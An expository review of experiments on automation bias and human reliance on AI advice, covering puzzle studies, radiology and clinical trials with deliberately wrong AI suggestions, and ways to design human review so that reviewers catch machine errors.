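Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people rely on a chatbot whose accuracy they don't know. In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

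Participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer the rest of the time, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant. Those with the assistant consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

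People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident in their answers, at 77.0 on a 100-point scale compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Their higher overall accuracy, about 51%, justified some of the extra confidence, but confidence rose by almost 12 points and accuracy by only about five. People who had received more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

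The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the assistant, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, the limit cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the assistant was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Even with the time limit, people who got correct advice did much better than people who had unlimited time but no assistant. The limit did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). Accuracy with wrong advice fell mainly because people who rejected it were less likely to find the right answer themselves.

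In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% among the other participants. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so seeing the assistant fail had made them more selective without putting them off using it.

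| Share of puzzles solved | Alone | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Rewards and feedback also helped people working alone, so wrong advice still did substantial harm. Compared with working alone, it lowered accuracy by about 19 points for people with rewards and feedback and about 12 points for the others, although the third experiment measured unaided accuracy with only one puzzle per person. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. This matters when designing a review, because employers can reward accuracy more easily than they can give reviewers immediate feedback.

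Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. People who enjoyed thinking hard or scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow it.

### Cognitive surrender or reasonable trust

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a machine's answer as one's own without examining it. They distinguish this from offloading, in which a person hands over a specific task but keeps reasoning, as when an accountant uses a calculator. Risko and Gilbert define offloading more broadly, so surrender is one kind of offloading under their definition.

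Shaw and Nave measured surrender through participants' answers. When participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, a case counted as surrender if they followed its advice (73.2% of cases) and as offloading if they rejected the advice and solved the puzzle (19.7%). In the other 7.1%, they rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong. This scoring can misdescribe what people did. A participant who worked through the assistant's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, while one who ignored the assistant's answer and solved the puzzle alone counts as having offloaded, despite doing all the work.

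The assistant's wrong answers were also ones that people often give unaided. In the first experiment, an assistant set to be wrong lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and participants consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles. If it had no effect on the other puzzles, it reduced the number of right answers by about 27 per 100 consultations (14.3 / 0.528). Participants followed it in about 80 of every 100 consultations, so in roughly two-thirds of the cases that count as surrender, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

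Following the assistant may also have been reasonable. Participants had little reason to suspect that researchers had rigged it, and someone who solves fewer than half of such puzzles alone should usually follow a source they believe is right 95% of the time. Based on the first experiment's figures, access to the assistant would raise average accuracy if it was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational". *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a Wharton Executive Education article about their work, makes the point more strongly, saying that deferring to AI may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

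Two things support their interpretation. First, these puzzles are easy to check. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, which is too much. People who followed the wrong answer either skipped this kind of check or did it badly. Second, in the third experiment, people who could earn money by checking, and who had often seen the assistant fail, still followed 57.9% of its wrong answers. But they had only a handful of puzzles to learn from, so their trust might have fallen further with time.

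The experiments therefore show that people often accept wrong answers they could have checked, but not whether this is surrender or reasonable trust. A better test would give everyone the same advice, vary what they knew about its source, and record whether they checked it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also calls for measuring checking directly. In that study, AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. They may have trusted the AI, found it easier to give an answer they already had in front of them, or missed reasons for doubt because the wording was fluent. The AI was almost always wrong, so people may behave differently with one that is usually right.

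If fluent, humanlike answers lead people to surrender, designers might reduce this by making answers plainer. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, Shaw and Nave did not test whether humanlike features cause surrender.

### From puzzles to professional work

Expertise did not make the dermatology doctors tested by Chanda and colleagues immune to bad advice, although professionals should notice errors in their own work more easily than most people notice them in trick puzzles. When the AI was wrong, the doctors finished with the right answer in 34% of cases. Shaw and Nave's participants, who were given trick puzzles, were right 19.7% of the time when they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, or 37.1% with rewards and feedback. The comparison is rough because the doctors had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have helped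 them, and the questions that the AI got wrong were probably harder than average.

The assistant's errors were also far more common than those of most systems in professional use. A doctor whose software is wrong in 2% of cases will see, on average, 49 correct results for each error. That doctor has better reason to trust the software than Shaw and Nave's participants had to trust the assistant, but less practice at catching mistakes. The experiments can't show which of these differences matters more, because they never varied the assistant's overall error rate.

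Checking is harder in professional work too. A participant can test a puzzle answer with simple arithmetic, while a doctor who doubts a diagnosis may have to order a scan and wait a week. On the metacognitive account, even a careful doctor will therefore accept more recommendations unchecked. Some of these will be wrong, so the doctor will accept some errors even without surrendering in Shaw and Nave's sense.

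High stakes and personal responsibility should make people less likely to rely on the machine. In Shaw and Nave's research, a participant who got a puzzle wrong lost at most 20 cents and a lottery entry, while a doctor who makes a mistake may harm a patient and face an inquiry. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* suggests that stakes help determine whether advice informs people's judgement or replaces it. But fear of blame can also lead a professional to follow the machine, if departing from it would be harder to defend afterwards. Shaw and Nave did not test personal accountability, and experiments with soldiers and cadets come closer to the conditions in which it matters.

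Each participant also used the assistant in a single session, whereas a radiologist may use the same software for years and could learn where it tends to fail, or get used to approving its results. The 80% rate at which people followed wrong advice in the first experiment is therefore a poor forecast for any hospital or court. The finding more likely to apply there is that people's reliance depends on what they believe about themselves and the machine, even when those beliefs are wrong.

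## Why reviewers miss the machine's errors

Trust only partly explains why reviewers miss a machine's errors, because they also miss errors made by machines they don't especially trust. Other tasks may distract them, or the machine's recommendation may direct them to the wrong evidence. Rare errors are also harder to notice. And if the machine and the reviewer work from the same faulty data, even a careful check can confirm a wrong answer.

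### Other tasks take the reviewer's attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. For some participants, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than those with the variable one.

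When monitoring was their only task, people noticed the failures very well, however reliable the system was. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were busy with other tasks. Most reviewers in hospitals and benefits offices are busy too. But the experiment does not show that people check a more reliable machine less, because the difference it found was between constant and changing reliability.

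*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in 1999. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

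Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. But the aided students gave more correct responses overall, an average of 88.67 compared with 83.68. These averages imply that the aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled correctly and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. It would therefore have done more harm than good if an error on those 12 events had been more than about 1.8 times as serious as an error on the others.

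Competition for attention does not fully explain these results. If the aided students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have followed the target better, but they did not. They also found the work just as difficult and reported as much effort.

The students underestimated the aid, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility missed more unannounced events and followed more wrong instructions. But the students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining mistakes they had already made.

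In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice alone does not remove complacency. Professionals usually have at least as many competing tasks as students in a simulator, and have seen the machine be right far more often.

### The recommendation changes what the reviewer looks for

The students in Skitka's experiment also followed the aid when the screen showed that it was wrong. On average, they obeyed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student obeyed none, and 23% obeyed all six. Yet every student remembered afterwards that the gauges were accurate. Skitka considered two explanations. People may act on an instruction without looking at the other evidence, or they may look at it and give it too little weight.

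Researchers have since used eye tracking to see where doctors look. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone, then the same 60 six weeks later with commercial AI software that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose a set with many AI errors, including 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy women whose images it marked.

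Of the cancers that the software missed, the median reader found 71% when working without it and 39% when working with it. With the software, readers also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. Gaze frequency fell by only about 6%, while the share of cancers found fell by almost half, so readers probably looked at many of the cancers and decided that they were harmless. However, the gaze figures are averages for the whole image, and the drop could have been much larger at the site of the cancer.

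The software's false alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. With the software, the median reader correctly cleared 39% of these healthy women, up from 21%. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes one normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks. Six of the ten readers had seen something suspicious when working alone, but only two did with the software. The readers may have inspected the marks, dismissed them and looked less carefully at the rest of the image.

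Another possible explanation is that the readers became more reluctant to call women back for tests, which alone would make them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. The readers always worked without the software first, so the study can't fully separate the software's effect from other changes over the six weeks.

Marks can help or mislead reviewers because they direct attention. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They were more accurate with AI and spent more time looking at the areas that contained tumours. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* adds that they spent less time on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the software has marked the right place, but any cancer it missed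 is in the area that now gets less attention. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites research showing that people rely too much on such marks, especially when the marks are on the screen from the start.

### Rare errors are harder to notice

The rarer something is, the more likely people are to miss it. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searched images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

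Specialists also miss more cancers when they see few of them. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists read the same cancers in two settings. They missed 30% in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set that contained many cancers. Because the cancers were the same, harder images can't explain the difference.

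The effect may be much larger for very rare things. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a luggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, though some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that about one mammogram in 100 shows cancer, but a particular sign of cancer may be ten times rarer. Machine errors could follow the same pattern. A reviewer might correct the software every day but see a case where it has mixed up two patients with the same name only once a year.

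These misses have several explanations. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner, and some get so used to answering "no" that they do it by mistake, then correct themselves if they get the chance. People also miss targets because they are bored. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared how often people's minds wandered when 10% of images contained a target and when 50% did, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason for the misses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that airport screeners and drivers also miss rare targets, and that most attempts to reduce the effect have had little success.

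The people in these experiments were searching for objects, not for mistakes in a machine's recommendations. But a reviewer who rarely finds the machine wrong is in a similar position, and will probably miss a larger share of its errors when it is wrong once in 100 cases than when it is wrong once in 10.

Careful reviewers can still miss more errors when the machine is very accurate. As the break-even formula showed, they can make only a few false overturns before these outweigh the errors they correct. They therefore have good reason to demand stronger evidence before changing a recommendation, even though this lets more errors through.

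### The reviewer and the machine use the same faulty data

Sometimes a reviewer pays attention, looks in the right place and still misses the error because the evidence is wrong. Suppose software and a doctor both judge whether each of 1,000 patients can safely take a drug, and each is wrong 100 times. If their errors are independent, they are both right for 810 patients and both wrong for ten. They agree on 820 patients, and only 1.2% of those answers are wrong.

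Now suppose that half of the machine's errors and half of the reviewer's come from the same 50 out-of-date medical records. Both are wrong about those 50 patients and, by chance, about three others. Both are right about roughly 853. They now agree on about 905 patients, and 5.8% of the shared answers are wrong. Neither is less accurate than before, but an answer they agree on is almost five times as likely to be wrong. They also agree more often, so a hospital that judged the review by its agreement rate would think the review had improved.

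The doctor could correct these errors by asking patients what they take, but not by reading the record more carefully. A later section covers the military strike on a school in Minab, where stale data that a person and a machine both relied on is also at issue.

A machine can also make reviewers agree with one another. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, agreement between readers rose from 26% to 72% when they had AI help. Much of this was real improvement, since their score for telling normal from abnormal scans rose from 68.9% to 90.0%, where guessing would give 50%. But they also followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed a problem and in about three-quarters of those where it raised a false alarm. A second opinion adds much less than it seems to if both people have seen the same wrong output.

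Skitka tested the effect of adding a second reviewer in another flight experiment, with 144 students. Some flew alone, and others had a co-pilot who shared responsibility for watching the gauges and map. The co-pilot made no significant difference to how many unannounced events the crews missed or how many wrong instructions they followed. Co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, and this competing demand on their attention may have contributed to the result.

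### Trials that give doctors wrong advice

Trials with doctors mostly measure the combined effect of these causes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

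*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* used a similar method for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in blood vessels. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. The table shows how often they correctly called a scan normal when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans called normal, no AI | Brain scans called normal, false AI finding |
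|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but it's unclear how much. Very experienced radiologists still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The false aneurysms had no effect on very experienced readers, but this result comes from only 30 readings.

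The mammogram figures probably overstate the harm from wrong advice. The radiologists never rated the images without a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated and wrong far too often for the figures to apply directly to practice. A lower error rate would not necessarily make reviewers safer, though, because rare errors are harder to notice.

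Researchers in Milan tested subtler errors by taking real AI ratings of mammograms and secretly moving 30% of them by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Radiologists followed the altered advice about a third of the time, AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports.

Written advice can mislead doctors too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's advice for one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the difference between the groups understates the harm to those who read the wrong advice. The course did not make the doctors immune to the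 errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because all of them had taken it.

Reviewers may still miss a machine's errors when they are shown the reasons for its recommendation. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Other studies found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the paper counts 12 cases in which adopting the AI's error harmed a pathologist's assessment. Those cases are 0.2% of all observations and 10% of the AI's errors. The second figure is more useful, and it is still far below the rates in the mammogram study.

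*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked experts to judge whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. They gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. In 29 cases this corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Although the paper reports a bias rate of only 7%, the switches introduced more errors than they corrected. Time pressure did not change how often experts made these switches, but it made their estimates less accurate when they did.

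These rates are low partly because of how they were calculated. Both pathology studies counted only the cases in which wrong advice replaced a judgement that had been, or would have been, right. The mammogram study counted every wrong rating, including those that radiologists would have given anyway. The denominator also matters, because dividing by all cases gives a much lower rate than dividing by only the cases in which the machine was wrong.

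People may also defer to the first opinion they see, whether it comes from a human or a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader checked a first reading by either a person or an AI system. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference, and reviewers may find it easier to overrule a machine than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% vs. 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

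In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane contrasts two studies that the journal *Radiology* published a week apart in July 2026. One is the eye-tracking study. In the other, AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of specialists. The results are compatible because AI can help radiologists with the cancers it finds and hinder them with those it misses, so the overall effect depends on how many it misses.

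In the eye-tracking study, using AI lowered readers' detection rate by 32 percentage points on the cancers the AI missed, which were 14 of the 40 in the set (35%). To offset that loss, readers would need to gain about 17 points on the cancers the AI found. If the AI missed only 10% of cancers and the loss on those stayed the same, a gain of about 3.6 points would be enough. Tests that contain many AI errors are therefore good for studying how reviewers fail, but they provide little evidence of whether a system helps patients overall.

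### How a better machine can do more harm

Suppose a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 80% of them, missing ten. A better machine makes only five errors in 1,000 cases, but because errors are now rare, reviewers catch just 30% of them and miss 3.5. Each person's risk of an uncaught error still falls from 1% to 0.35%.

But a better machine is also likely to get more use. If the institution now handles ten times as many cases, the machine makes 50 errors again, and reviewers miss 35 of them.

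| | Cases | Machine's errors | Share caught | Errors that escape | Escaped errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 1,000 | 50 | 80% | 10 | 10 |
| Better machine | 1,000 | 5 | 30% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Better machine, more cases | 10,000 | 50 | 30% | 35 | 3.5 |

The number of escaped errors is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*),

where *N* is the number of cases, *e* the machine's error rate and *c* the reviewers' catch rate. Total harm rises when the number of cases grows by more than the harm per case shrinks. Here, harm per case falls by a factor of about 2.9, so the better machine does more total harm once the institution handles more than about 2,860 cases. If reviewers had still caught 80% of errors, ten would have escaped in 10,000 cases, the same number as before. The rise from ten to 35 therefore comes entirely from the lower catch rate.

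A fall from 80% to 30% is steep, although the luggage game produced a larger one for very rare items. The specialists reading mammograms found 88% of cancers when cancers were common and 70% when they were rare. At those rates, reviewers would miss six of the old machine's errors in 1,000 cases and 15 of the better machine's in 10,000, so the total would still rise, but by much less.

A smaller improvement in the machine can do harm even if the number of cases stays the same. If the new machine makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases instead of 50, and reviewers catch fewer than half of those 20, they will miss more than the ten they missed before. This can't happen with the machine that makes only five errors, because at most five could be missed even if nobody checked its work.

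Whether the extra 9,000 cases leave people worse off depends on how those cases would otherwise have been handled. If officials had been deciding them by hand with an error rate of 2%, they would have made 180 errors, while the machine and its reviewers would let through only 31.5. The expansion would then prevent a good deal of harm. But if the machine makes it easy to open fraud investigations that nobody would otherwise have opened, every person it wrongly accuses is an additional victim. The institution would have to weigh those people against the fraud it uncovers, and a falling error rate per case would not show how many of them there are.

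## Arranging a review that catches errors

An institution that wants reviewers to catch more errors can change what they see first, what evidence they get, how long they have and whether anyone else looks at the case. Most of these changes require more staff time, and some also lead reviewers to reject more correct recommendations.

### What the reviewer sees first

A reviewer who sees the machine's recommendation first may never form an independent opinion, so one remedy is to ask for the reviewer's own answer before revealing the machine's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and prompts people to think. Making people wait for the recommendation, or click to see it, is meant to do the same.

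Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three steps in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others first had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

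When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people with a forcing step and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing more than tripled the rate of correct choices but recovered less than half of the accuracy lost by using the AI. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than the other two.

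Across all the questions, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57% with it, 56% without). These averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five points on the rest. If the same changes applied to a machine that was wrong in only 4% of cases, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about four points. The five-point loss is a rough estimate, but even a much smaller loss would outweigh the gain when the machine is rarely wrong.

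Later evidence is also mixed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's view first and doctors who answered first did not differ significantly in overall score. But those who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. Doctors who answered first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, though this difference could be due to chance.

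One problem with answering first is that people stick to their answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrest. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted their own, and rejected its advice 80% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them. Answering first can therefore lead reviewers to keep their mistakes as well as their good judgements.

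The reviewer's answer can influence the machine too. Doctors in the answer-first group of Everett's trial pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Although the system was instructed to analyse the case independently, its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% of a sample in which it had not seen the doctor's answer. Each sample had just 29 cases, but the difference is large. A simple remedy is to have the software produce its answer before it receives the reviewer's.

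Answering first also leaves a record of what the reviewer would have done alone. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers in two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. This let the researchers compare the two plans for the same patient. A hospital could use such records to help measure its catch rate.

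The machine can also give reviewers information without recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased system recommended an action, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system gave a descriptive flag instead, their decisions remained unbiased. Reviewers still have to work out what to do with a flag, so the machine saves them less effort. Forcing steps may not offer the same protection. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of mental health emergencies in which they failed to reduce the effect of biased AI.

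### What evidence comes with the recommendation

Many systems explain their recommendations, but a language model can write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with AI more often whether or not it was correct. It also cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely help because they don't let people verify the answer.

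An explanation is most useful when it makes the recommendation easier to check. Suppose software recommends a lower dose of a drug because a patient has poor kidney function. A paragraph about kidneys and drug clearance may be persuasive, but the doctor still has to find the blood test. A link to the test result lets the doctor confirm its value and date in a few seconds. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources and visible contradictions were associated with less reliance on wrong ones.

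In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use evidence when they also have an explanation. They asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which it had judged wrongly. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen and had up to five minutes per claim. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

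| | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used wrong verdicts, but people who got them were much less likely to open all the evidence. They may have found the explanation or a single document sufficient. Skipping the rest saves time if the explanation describes the evidence accurately, but it's risky if the explanation leaves out the document that contradicts the verdict. Because every group had access to the evidence, the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped.

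Placing the documents on the same screen probably encouraged people to read them. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed links to outside sources only 10–28% of the time. But people can misjudge the evidence they read. Some of Warren's participants trusted documents more if they contained statistics, even without knowing who wrote the documents. *VArify* (2026) cites research in which even specialists trusted wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

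A machine can also display how certain it is of each verdict, but this helps only if its high-certainty verdicts are right more often than its low-certainty ones. In Warren's experiment they were not, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts at each level. People still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. A misleading certainty score can therefore make reviewers more likely to accept wrong verdicts and overlook correct ones.

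Evidence on whether it helps to show people an AI's uncertainty is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study in which confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's reliability. But in the meal experiment, telling people when the AI was uncertain did not significantly improve their choices. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered questions and then saw advice from GPT-4o. The researchers had selected the advice so that it was right half the time. Some participants saw highlights on words in which the model had low confidence. On questions from a law school admission test, the highlights made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but people also tended to follow less of the good advice. A simple reminder to verify the answer worked better on these questions, though it did not help on a task that involved estimating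 quantities.

An institution should check confidence scores against past cases before displaying them. About 90% of the recommendations marked 90% confident should have been right. This should hold separately for each important group of cases, such as claims with typed records and claims with handwritten ones.

### How much time each case gets

Good evidence doesn't help a reviewer who has no time to read it. An institution that handles 1,000 cases a day needs about 167 hours of review time, or 21 eight-hour shifts, to spend ten minutes on each case. At 20 seconds each, one person can review them all in less than six hours.

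| Time per case | Hours per day | Shifts, rounded up | What a reviewer could plausibly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | Name, date and any obvious mismatch between the case and the recommendation |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 5 | A short summary and one document behind the recommendation |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 21 | The main documents in a short file, with some time to weigh them |

A reviewer can't read a medical file in 20 seconds, which is enough time for about 80 words at 240 words a minute. Making the reviewer accountable for the result won't change this. Even ten minutes may be too short for a hard case. The doctors in Everett's trial averaged about ten and a half minutes per case when they saw the AI's view first, and these were written cases with no patient to examine.

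Small delays in each case also add up. If answering first takes an extra 57 seconds, 1,000 cases need another 16 hours of work, or two shifts. A 30-second wait adds just over one shift unless reviewers can use the time for other work.

Selective referral, in which people review only the cases the machine marks as uncertain, leaves more time for each one. Suppose the machine marks 200 of the 1,000 cases. Spending ten minutes on each takes 33 hours, the same as spending two minutes on every case. If those 200 cases contain 60% of the machine's errors and ten-minute reviews catch 60% of the errors in them, selective referral catches 36% of all the errors. Two-minute reviews of every case would be better if they caught more than 36%. But if the uncertain cases contained 90% of the errors, selective referral would catch 54%, which two-minute reviews might not match.

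The main weakness of selective referral is that nobody sees the machine's confident mistakes. Reviewing a random sample of the cases that weren't referred would reveal some of these mistakes. If the 800 confident cases contain 16 errors, a daily sample of 20 will include an error only about once every two and a half days. Sampling can help an institution discover that its confidence scores are unreliable, but it won't protect most of the people those errors affect.

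Labelling cases as safe can also change how people handle them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes software that put mammograms it classified as normal in a separate list so that radiologists could read them faster. Some radiologists read these with the AI software and then switched to another program for the rest, partly to make later discussions with colleagues easier. The researchers had to change their analysis because the choice of software depended on the AI's prediction. In a system like this, radiologists may read a mammogram that shows cancer too quickly if the software has labelled it normal.

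### When extra steps backfire

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, tried to limit interruptions by showing alerts only when its software found a possible problem. Clinicians wrote their notes as usual while a language model checked them in the background. A green tick meant no concern, and a yellow bell marked advice that clinicians could choose to read. A red pop-up marked a serious concern, and clinicians had to acknowledge it before continuing, though they could keep their original decision.

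In early tests, the system checked the notes too late, when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Penda moved the checks earlier, but then acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check of unfinished notes and produce another alert. Low alert thresholds also produced so many warnings that clinicians might start to ignore them. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case an alert was on its way.

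The software checked the notes of two groups of clinicians but showed its alerts to only one. During the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left only slightly fewer of those concerns unresolved than clinicians who could not. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and the number of unresolved concerns fell substantially. OpenAI, which funded the study and took part in the analysis, reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the system. A clinic that installed similar software without the coaching might see much smaller gains.

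Better decisions also don't always lead to measurably better health. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that AI help improved clinicians' decisions in the later Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, but the trial found no significant effect on treatment failure.

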